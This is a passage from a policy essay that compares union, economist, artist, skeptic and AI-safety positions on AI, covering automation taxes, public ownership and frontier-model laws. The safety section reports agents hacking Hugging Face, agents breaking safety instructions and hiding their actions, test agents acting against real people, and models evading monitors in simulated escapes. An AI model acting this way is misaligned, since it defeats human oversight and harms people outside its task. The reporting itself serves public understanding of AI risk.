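AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler rejects what she calls the "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights. The federation argues that involving employees prevents expensive failures, because they know their work better than distant engineers do. It expects the benefits of AI introduced without rules to go to technology companies and shareholders, with little for customers or the public. Some union-backed laws help customers directly. California's AB 1609, sponsored by a communications workers' union, requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request.

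The objection is strong against the safety-operator bill, which would preserve a job by removing the technology's main economic benefit. It is much weaker against human review of firings, which costs little and protects new hires as much as veterans. Limits on synthetic performers may help newcomers most, since a studio can more easily replace an unknown actor in a small part than a star whom audiences pay to see.

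Unions also train newcomers, and the AFL-CIO wants joint programs with employers, including registered apprenticeships, to prepare people for changing jobs. These programs could address part of the objection, but only if employers are still hiring when the apprentices finish.

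## Redirection: building AI for different purposes

Unions usually bargain over tools that someone else has already designed. Redirection starts earlier, with what AI companies build and who decides.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine two AI tools that an airline might buy to help maintain its planes. One would guide an untrained person through a repair. The other would suggest tests to a certified mechanic, fill in the paperwork and generate practice cases for training. Either could keep the planes flying, but the first would make a mechanic's training nearly worthless, while the second would make it more valuable.

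A regulator could require the maker of the screwdriver tool to prove that the repairs are safe, but the company would still choose what to build. Redistribution would tax the company's profits and give the money to mechanics who lost their jobs, without changing the tool. Redirection would lead developers to build the mechanic's assistant instead, perhaps by funding the research. Some policies combine these aims. For example, a government that owned half the company could share out its profits and vote on what it builds.

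### Why companies might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Many useful tools don't meet this definition. Software that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work can raise nurses' pay, but it makes doctors' skills less scarce. Only technologies that create new tasks for people are unambiguously pro-worker. Computer networks, for example, gave electricians new kinds of cabling to plan, install and maintain.

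The economists think AI is better suited to such uses than to full automation. A system that works alone has to be right almost every time, but one that advises an expert can be useful despite occasional errors, as long as the expert notices them. Leading models scored lower on Humanity's First Exam when they had to be right repeatedly, which supports this point. But in some studies that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, a person paired with AI did worse than the person or the AI would have done alone.

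The economists argue that companies may pass over these tools, however productive, because a technology that lowers total output can still leave more for the owners. Suppose a firm's specialists produce $10 million a year and earn $6 million of it because they are hard to replace. Software that lets the firm use cheaper staff might cut output to $9.5 million and wages to $4 million, raising the owners' share from $4 million to $5.5 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. A firm in conflict with a union has a further reason to reduce its dependence on its staff.

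AI developers build what these customers want, and start-ups build what they can sell to the big developers. The economists also blame a belief among AI researchers that the field's highest goal is a machine that exceeds all human abilities. Its influence is hard to measure, but OpenAI defines its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

### How taxes can tip the choice

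American taxes fall much more heavily on wages than on the machines that might replace workers. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated effective tax rates in the 2010s of 25.5% to 33.5% on labor and 10% on software and equipment. The rate on software and equipment fell to 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Congress cut taxes on investment again in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) puts the new corporate rates at 3.3% for equipment and 1.8% for software, though it uses a different method.

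Suppose a company can hire a worker or buy software to do the same job for a year. The worker wants $60,000 after tax. The software would lose $60,000 in value over the year, and investors want an $18,000 return after tax. The tax rate is 25% on wages and 1.8% on the investors' return.

| | Worker | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $60,000 | $78,000 |
| Tax | $20,000 | $330 |
| Total cost to the company | $80,000 | $78,330 |

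Without taxes, the company would hire the worker and save $18,000. With taxes, it buys the software and saves $1,670, while the government loses up to $20,000 in revenue and gains $330. If the tax rate were 25% on both, the software would cost $84,000 and the company would hire the worker. But if the software cost only $20,000 before tax, the company would buy it under any of these rates.

The case for an automation tax concerns jobs like the one in the table, where replacing a worker barely saves money. In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, the best such tax, with other taxes unchanged, was about 10%. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. A larger reform, which cut the tax on labor to about 18% and raised the tax on capital to about 27%, would increase employment by 4%, but the welfare gain would equal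 only 0.38% of consumption. These estimates describe the economy before generative AI.

*Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson's reply for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argues that companies can already deduct wages in full, so letting them deduct machines immediately only treats the two equally. That is true of the tax on company profits, but workers and employers also pay income and payroll taxes on wages, and the $20,000 in the example represents those taxes. Watson also cites a study of 17 countries that found robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked. The study also found some harm to low-skilled workers, and because it covered 1993 to 2007, it is limited evidence about AI.

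The Congressional Research Service's figures weaken one part of the economists' case, because a corporation's spending on training its staff faces the same 1.8% tax rate as software. The tax code therefore makes it expensive to employ people, but not to train existing staff.

### Public money and narrower tools

Governments could also redirect AI through what they buy. Public insurance programs pay for 43% of American health care, or $2.1 trillion a year, and governments pay for 92% of school spending up to age 18. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. Public money can spread a technology quickly, though officials may not choose the right one. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that did not, the share with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in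 less than a decade.

The economists would also direct some of the roughly $3 billion a year the federal government has spent on AI research toward tools that work well with people. They support stricter antitrust enforcement, payment for people whose expertise companies use to train AI, and more say for workers, which unions already seek through bargaining.

Safety groups have a different reason to want narrower tools. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that amplify human abilities, rather than what the group's president calls a "race-to-replace humans" (Hardin 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can help a drug researcher, but it can't do the researcher's job or run a company.

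Some skeptics, including one whom Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed, prefer smaller models, which use less electricity and can keep private data on a person's own computer. But size is a poor guide to purpose, because a small model can still write spam or replace a translator. As AI methods improve, small models will also be able to do what large ones do today.

Publicly owned AI would put a government, university or cooperative in charge of the model. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025, after training it on a public supercomputer. In the United States, the advocacy group Public Knowledge hoped, in *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan*, that the government would prioritize AI research in scientific institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues don't expect the federal government to become a leading developer, and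 would have it set goals that others compete to meet. Public ownership also doesn't determine what a model is used for, since a government could use its own to teach reading or to watch protesters.

### Half of every large AI company

The most ambitious American proposal is a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock that would give a public fund half of each company. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, says that a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public, and that an annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

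The votes are a form of redirection, since the commission could use them to oppose, for example, a product designed to eliminate jobs. The payments are redistribution, and they look much less certain. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. The shareholders who own the other half would receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledges that many of the companies aren't profitable.

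Other people want the public to have a share without that much control. President Trump has said that "pieces could be given to the American public". OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving up 5% of their stock, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*. Other shareholders could outvote a 5% owner, so this is almost purely redistribution. A government that profits from AI has less reason to restrict it, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want insurance against regulation.

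In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) similarly objects that the larger stake would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never failed. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue the companies with other money, and people who had come to rely on $1,000 a year might want it to. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes in major companies and say critics overlook their "civic dividends".

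### An agenda without AI at the center

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, helped launch the People's AI Action Plan in July 2025 as an alternative to the White House plan. More than 90 organizations joined, including unions, climate groups, consumer advocates and a group called Stop Gen AI. In a joint statement, they ask for AI that delivers "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". The coalition leaves concrete proposals to its members, which made it easier for so many to sign but means it has no bill that a legislator could introduce.

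Much of the AI Now Institute's program is resistance and regulation. It recommends campaigns against data centers and against the use of AI to set prices and wages, along with more worker organizing. Only the last of its five strategies, which calls for "public-centered innovation without AI at the center", is clearly about redirection. The institute's *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI* argues that an economy can't rest on one concentrated industry, noting that AI companies produced over 80% of US stock market gains in 2025. It recommends investing in other industries that provide good jobs.

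AI Now's argument goes further than the economists' plan. Acemoglu and colleagues want better AI for teachers, while someone who follows AI Now might spend the same money on more teachers. The Climate and Community Institute would likewise redirect the government's support for large-scale construction to clean energy, schools, libraries, social housing and public transit.

In October 2026 the AI Now Institute co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York on how the public can regain control over AI. According to coverage listed by the institute, Mayor Zohran Mamdani used the event to back a major expansion of the state's data center moratorium. Officials already know how to impose a moratorium, and it is easier to explain to an audience than a new direction for research.

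### Whether ordinary skeptics want redirection

Sharing the gains from AI is popular, but there is little evidence on whether the public wants to change what AI is for. In June 2026, 69% of US adults supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Support was 82% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans. When the question named Sanders, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. The overall difference is small enough to be due to chance.

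The question offered no alternative, and support for AI policies can fall sharply when people have one. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) polled 1,000 adults in July and let them choose any of seven ideas for AI policy. Only 40% chose the most popular idea, a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend. The two questions covered different proposals, and people often skip items on a list that they would support if asked directly, so the true level of support probably lies between the two results.

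Both polls covered all adults, not just skeptics, and mainly measured support for redistribution. Someone can want $1,000 a year from OpenAI without caring whether it builds tutoring software or automated call centers. Neither poll included questions about whether the government should build its own models or whether research money should go to narrow tools. The forum evidence doesn't settle these questions either. Most of the actions that Zhang and colleagues counted on Reddit were ways to keep AI away from artists' work, and only one participant among the Bluesky and Mastodon users expressed a wish for a cooperative that runs its own AI.

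The advocates of redirection as a program are mainly economists, advocacy groups and a few politicians, but some working people express the idea in their own terms. Cathy Kennedy, president of National Nurses United, said in support of the People's AI Action Plan that nurses favor AI that helps them care for patients and oppose AI that companies use to cut labor costs. Kennedy leads a union, so her statement is an organization's position, but it is close to the economists' distinction between the two airline tools.

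Public ownership would also require people to trust the government. CBS News found that most Americans doubt government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI. They trust the companies even less. Verasight found that 49% would give the government the final say in a dispute over AI safety, while 15% would give it to the companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a similar preference. But people who would give the government the final say in a dispute may still not want it to run the companies.

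### Whether governments can choose well

The economist Joshua Gans argues that nobody can reliably tell which AI is pro-worker. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads expertise can help many workers and still lower the pay for it. Education has the same effect, and hardly anyone calls universal schooling anti-worker. Gans also doubts the economists' example of an AI teaching aid, which might lead schools to hire more teachers or might let people with less training do the job. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that the federal government can't plan.

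This is a serious problem for any policy under which officials pick tools, but it matters much less for taxes on labor and capital. Congress could bring those tax rates closer together without predicting what a teaching aid will do, and let schools and companies choose their own tools. A special automation tax falls between these cases because tax officials would have to decide whether software replaces workers or assists them, and the same program may do both.

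Gans also says that the economists' recommendations don't follow from any identified market failure. That criticism is fair for broad advice such as more AI expertise in government, but less fair for the tax proposal, which addresses a specific distortion that economists can measure.

The Climate and Community Institute points out that governments already steer AI through subsidies, tax rates and deregulation, so leaving current policy alone would also favor some uses over others. But this doesn't make officials better at choosing among them. AI Now describes how Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used AI to look for budget cuts, which shows what a government that AI Now's members distrust might do with more control. Acemoglu and colleagues would limit the damage from bad choices by offering prizes that many teams compete for. This approach requires letting many publicly funded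 firms fail, which they admit American politics may not tolerate.

### Whether narrow AI can stay narrow

A country that funded only specialized tools might miss discoveries made with general models, which can work on mathematics as well as write software and answer emails. Specialized products also often run on general models, so buying a teaching aid can help pay for the next, more powerful system.

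Whether redirection satisfies skeptics depends on what they fear. Acemoglu and colleagues say that pro-worker AI isn't a distinct technology but a different way to use existing ones. That is enough for a mechanic who wants an assistant rather than a replacement, but it wouldn't reassure someone who fears that the underlying model will escape control. Some specialized systems, however, are distinct from general ones. A protein predictor, for example, can't negotiate or write code. Scher and colleagues would restrict general systems while letting work on specialized ones continue.

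General models also cast doubt on the economists' forecast. In February 2026, they called human-level AI a distant goal and said AI was not ready to automate most expert work. By November, the best agent matched professionals on about four in ten of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. A 10% tax won't deter a company that can get complete projects from a machine for a small fraction of a salary. If such substitution becomes common, taxes could still raise money for people who lose work, but they would do less to keep them employed. The economists answer that it is foolish to plan as if such AI were certain, because tools and training for workers would still be valuable if it arrived late. That is a good reason to try redirection, but not to rely on it alone.

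### Whether redirection is surrender

A better version of generative AI offers little to people who reject the technology altogether. A publicly owned image generator would still take work away from illustrators, and a chatbot run by a cooperative would offend Joe Allen as much as one run by OpenAI. These opponents may also fear that public funding and ownership stakes will give millions of people an interest in AI's success, making it harder to stop later.

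The People's AI Action Plan partly answers this objection, because its statement says affected communities should be able to decide that "some AI technologies are never used at all." Redirection can therefore include refusing AI in a school or hospital. Sanders also says the public must be able to slow AI down, and his commission could vote to do so. But the president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so leaders who wanted American dominance in AI could appoint people who would vote to speed it up.

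## What AI safety researchers want, compared with skeptics' demands

AI safety researchers work on how to keep AI under control. Changing what AI is used for would not reassure people whose main fear is that nobody can control it. Most of these researchers want governments to require outside tests of the most powerful models, public reports of accidents, and better security at AI companies. Many also want limits on using AI to build better AI, a way to slow or stop development, and more research on control. They disagree about whether to stop development now and whether someone who cares about safety should work at an AI company.

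### Why they are worried

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, reviewed the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory." The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, a problem companies can fix. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found no assurance that people can reliably control such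 agents today.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which agents with internet access went well beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work. Outside testers can therefore cause the kind of accident they are trying to prevent, which is a reason to set rules for them too. It is only a weak reason to stop testing, because companies would still be running the same models.

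Since nobody can guarantee how an agent will behave, developers rely on monitors. A monitor is often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can block a harmful step. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. These tests show what models can do when told to escape. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of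 what they would do unprompted.

AI is also improving faster. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. If each model trains the next, a flaw that people miss in one could carry over to its successors, and people would have less time to find it.

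### What they ask governments to require

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law based on five principles. The law would cover testing and auditing, risk assessments, outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of the most advanced AI.

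The evaluators would have the same access as employees, so they could notice problems that a test of the finished model would miss. METR's work at Anthropic shows a limit of this idea. Anthropic gave METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public can't check it. Inside evaluators would be much more useful if they could also show everything to a government agency with the power to act.

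Many researchers want companies to report accidents. In October more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to standardize how companies contain AI and to keep a record of failures, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Companies would report every containment failure to the body, and the reports would eventually become public. The scientists also want models capable of hacking to be disconnected from the internet by default, according to Kervin (2026) in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*. The UN panel points to aviation and medicine, which already learn from accident reports.

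Security matters partly because a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what people intend (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). The delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Even if most of these were minor, a company that promotes itself as careful still had much security work to do.

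Amodei's speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because older models could continue the research during each wait. The longer period might still give safety researchers useful time, while the shorter one mostly tests whether a company can follow such a rule.

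All these measures allow more time for research on control. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design and respects human safety instructions. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signers wanted the ability to slow AI down if necessary, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. They argued that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

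*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. About half of the signers in that count worked at Anthropic. Organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many signers were not safety researchers, so the letter is good evidence that worry has spread beyond safety teams, though it doesn't show what the other 96% of employees think.

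The moderate request attracted people with different aims. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, known as viemccoy, signed but said, "I'm not in favor of stopping." Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, also signed, though he had criticized the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. He does not know whether a slowdown will be necessary but thinks having no plan for one would be negligent.

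Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the letter was "softpedaling". He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge with either risk of collapse would be closed immediately. He also doubts that security measures could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz endorses the letter but agrees that it understates the danger. He thinks the vague wording was worth it because it allowed more people to sign.

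That tradeoff is reasonable for a request to prepare. A government that built the tools would still have to decide when to use them, and the signers have not agreed on when it should.

### Build it carefully or prohibit it

In 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute described two camps among people who work on AI safety. One wants to build superintelligence carefully, usually arguing that someone will build it anyway, so a responsible company or country should do it first. The other would prohibit it at least until developers can meet strict safety standards. Tegmark says he invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign the Statement on Superintelligence and none signed.

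Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks a careful company can get its rivals to copy its safety practices, especially if it is ahead of them, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

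Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is proposing to slow to 85, when the driver should stop. The comparison conveys how uncertain the danger is, but it leaves out Amodei's main objection to stopping, that other developers would keep going. That objection is why most proposals for a halt from safety researchers involve an international agreement.

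Tegmark also associated the careful builders with voluntary commitments and the prohibitionists with binding rules. That division no longer fits Amodei, who now asks for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already argued in September that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether development should continue at all while governments write the rules and researchers work on control.

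Some people want a pause but also want very capable AI eventually. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, posted in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, drew about 30 voters. The most popular option was to pause AI now if the whole world did so. Voters also strongly supported making progress very slow, pausing after a major disaster, and pausing if AI greatly sped up its own development. They strongly opposed never building artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most things people can. The sample was tiny and self-selected, and the voters may not have been researchers, so the poll can't measure how common these views are.

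The poll's example of great acceleration was a tenfold speed-up, far above METR's estimate of about twofold. Almost no respondents supported pausing because of mass unemployment, though the example was a rate above 20%. Many union members would probably consider unemployment that high a very good reason to pause.

### Whether to work at the companies

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio asked safety-minded staff to quit. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and he doesn't expect enough regulation in time. In September, he had told the UN Security Council that the companies admit the risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor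 Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

Bengio says he is not judging those who stay, and he accepts that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. The LessWrong voters mostly thought it was fine to take a safety job even at a less careful company, though they voted before the accidents of 2026. If everyone who worried about AI resigned, the companies would lose the people most likely to notice and report a problem. But having those people on staff can also make a company look safer than it is. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that safety concerns can affect its schedule, but it does not show whether safety staff could stop a release that mattered to investors.

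### Laws on the most powerful models

Safety researchers have won some of what they ask for, but their first major attempt in the United States failed. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, several large AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

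In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, with Anthropic's support. It took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against employees who warn of such risks. The law does not require outside tests or let officials block a release. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size; Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit over pirated books.

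New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul negotiated changes that made it resemble California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act gives something to artists as well as safety researchers, because it also makes developers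 publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

Congress could still override the state laws through federal preemption. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor rather than a ceiling, so that states could go further in most areas. The AFL-CIO has made a request that is nearly identical in substance and wording.

### Ten policies compared

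The table gives each group's usual position. The unions column is based on the AFL-CIO's principles, state bills and Hollywood contracts, and the artists column is based on Ed Newton-Rex's statement, the Human Artistry Campaign and the copyright lawsuits. For safety researchers, the main sources are the two 2026 letters, the Statement on Superintelligence, Amodei's proposals and the laws above. Nobody has surveyed skeptics on all ten policies, so their column combines public polls, consultations and campaigns, and is the least certain. "Rarely mention" means that a policy is absent from a group's main demands, though individual members may care a great deal about it.

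| Policy | Skeptics | Unions | Artists | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence | Divided | Rarely mention | Rarely mention | Divided |
| Limit AI that improves AI | Rarely mention | Rarely mention | Rarely mention | Support, but divided on how strictly |
| Require outside tests of powerful models | Support | Rarely mention | Rarely mention | Support |
| Require transparency | Support | Support | Support | Support |
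| Make companies pay for harm | Support | Support | Support | Support |
| Require human review of decisions about workers | Support | Support | Rarely mention | Rarely mention |
| Restrict chatbots for children | Support | Rarely mention | Rarely mention | Rarely mention |
| Halt new data centers | Divided | Divided | Rarely mention | Rarely mention |
| Require permission and pay for training data | Support | Support | Support | Rarely mention |
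| Share AI profits with the public | Divided | Support | Rarely mention | Rarely mention |

Some of these entries are simplified. Unions are divided on data centers. Construction workers get jobs from them, but other unions have joined a coalition whose organizers campaign against them. Most Americans like the idea of sharing AI profits, but skeptics who reject the technology may see a dividend as a bribe. Anthropic is an exception among safety-minded organizations here. Axios reports that it has proposed capital accounts and wage insurance to help people cope with economic disruption.

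All four groups support transparency and liability, and none opposes outside testing. These policies have wide appeal because people can support them without agreeing about what AI will do. For example, neither capability doubters nor safety researchers want to rely on a company's own claims, but doubters expect tests to show that those claims are exaggerated, while safety researchers expect them to reveal dangerous abilities.

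Critics of the industry also tend to distrust companies that offer to regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Bengio has a similar complaint, though he is far more worried about extinction than many critics are.

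The agreement on transparency is weaker than it looks in the table, because each group wants different information. An illustrator wants a list of the works a company trained on, a warehouse packer wants the data behind a low score, and a safety researcher wants test results and reports of escaped agents. California's SB 53 covers only what the safety researcher wants. One law can serve several groups, as the EU's rules do, but lawmakers have to include each kind of disclosure deliberately. They have to do the same for each kind of test, since testing whether a model helps with bioweapons won't reveal that a hiring tool rejects older applicants.

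Safety researchers seldom ask for training-data licenses because a license doesn't change what a model can do. A model trained on licensed novels could escape as easily as one trained on pirated copies. Similarly, moving a data center away from a town's wells doesn't make the models inside it safer. Some researchers also have a financial interest in licensing. About half of the signers in the July count worked for Anthropic, which had defended in court its use of books for training.

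The groups may differ most on ordinary use of AI. The LessWrong voters generally thought it acceptable to pay for AI but not to invest in it. Most of the visual artists in the study that Luccioni and LaCroix cite refused to use AI at all. Safety researchers often need the models for their work, and one more subscription hardly affects the risk of catastrophe. But an artist who sees each generated picture as a lost commission has good reason to object to even one subscription.

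Skeptics and safety researchers are each divided among themselves over prohibiting superintelligence, for nearly opposite reasons. Some skeptics think superintelligence is a fantasy, while Amodei thinks it is coming and companies can build it safely.

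## Where skeptics and safety groups have cooperated and clashed

Skeptics and safety groups have cooperated most effectively when they wanted to stop something. In 2025 they twice helped keep Congress from overriding state AI laws. In March 2026 many of them signed a list of principles, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, although it leaves out some of what skeptics want most. But they have also backed rival candidates, disagreed about which dangers are real, and distrusted each other's motives.

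### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 political, religious, union and community leaders at a hotel in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in. The institute's page for the meeting lists staff of the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the safety group PauseAI US. At least 94% of attendees approved each principle.

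The Future of Life Institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry to the meeting. In 2017 it had published a more optimistic set of 23 principles, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money. But the institute also chose the guests, so their near-unanimity is weak evidence of wider agreement. Neither the Heritage Foundation nor the ACLU is on the institute's list of organizations that signed.

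The Future of Life Institute now counts 908 individual signers and 313 organizations. Many of the organizations are small businesses, so the names matter more than the number. The signers include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Yoshua Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). Ed Newton-Rex, who organized the artists' statement against unlicensed training, also signed, as did Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the economists who want pro-worker AI. One prominent signer from the industry is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead AI at Microsoft. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO, a separate entity, did not.

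The declaration has 33 principles under five themes: human control of AI, concentrated power, childhood and relationships, individual liberty, and companies' responsibility for harm. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34, probably because the New Orleans draft lists one principle, on honesty about what AI can do, under two themes.

| Group | What the declaration offers it | What is missing |
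|---|---|---|
| Safety groups | A prohibition on superintelligence until it has scientific consensus and public support, off switches, and no AI that improves itself autonomously | Who decides when the prohibition ends, and any limit on computing power |
| Parents and religious groups | No chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment, safety tests for chatbots, and no legal personhood for AI | How companies would find out who is a child |
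| Unions | Broad sharing of AI's benefits, and democratic support for major changes to work | Bargaining rights and notice of layoffs |
| Artists | Labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | Permission and pay for training |
| Opponents of data centers | No government bailouts for AI companies | Electricity, water, land and tax breaks |

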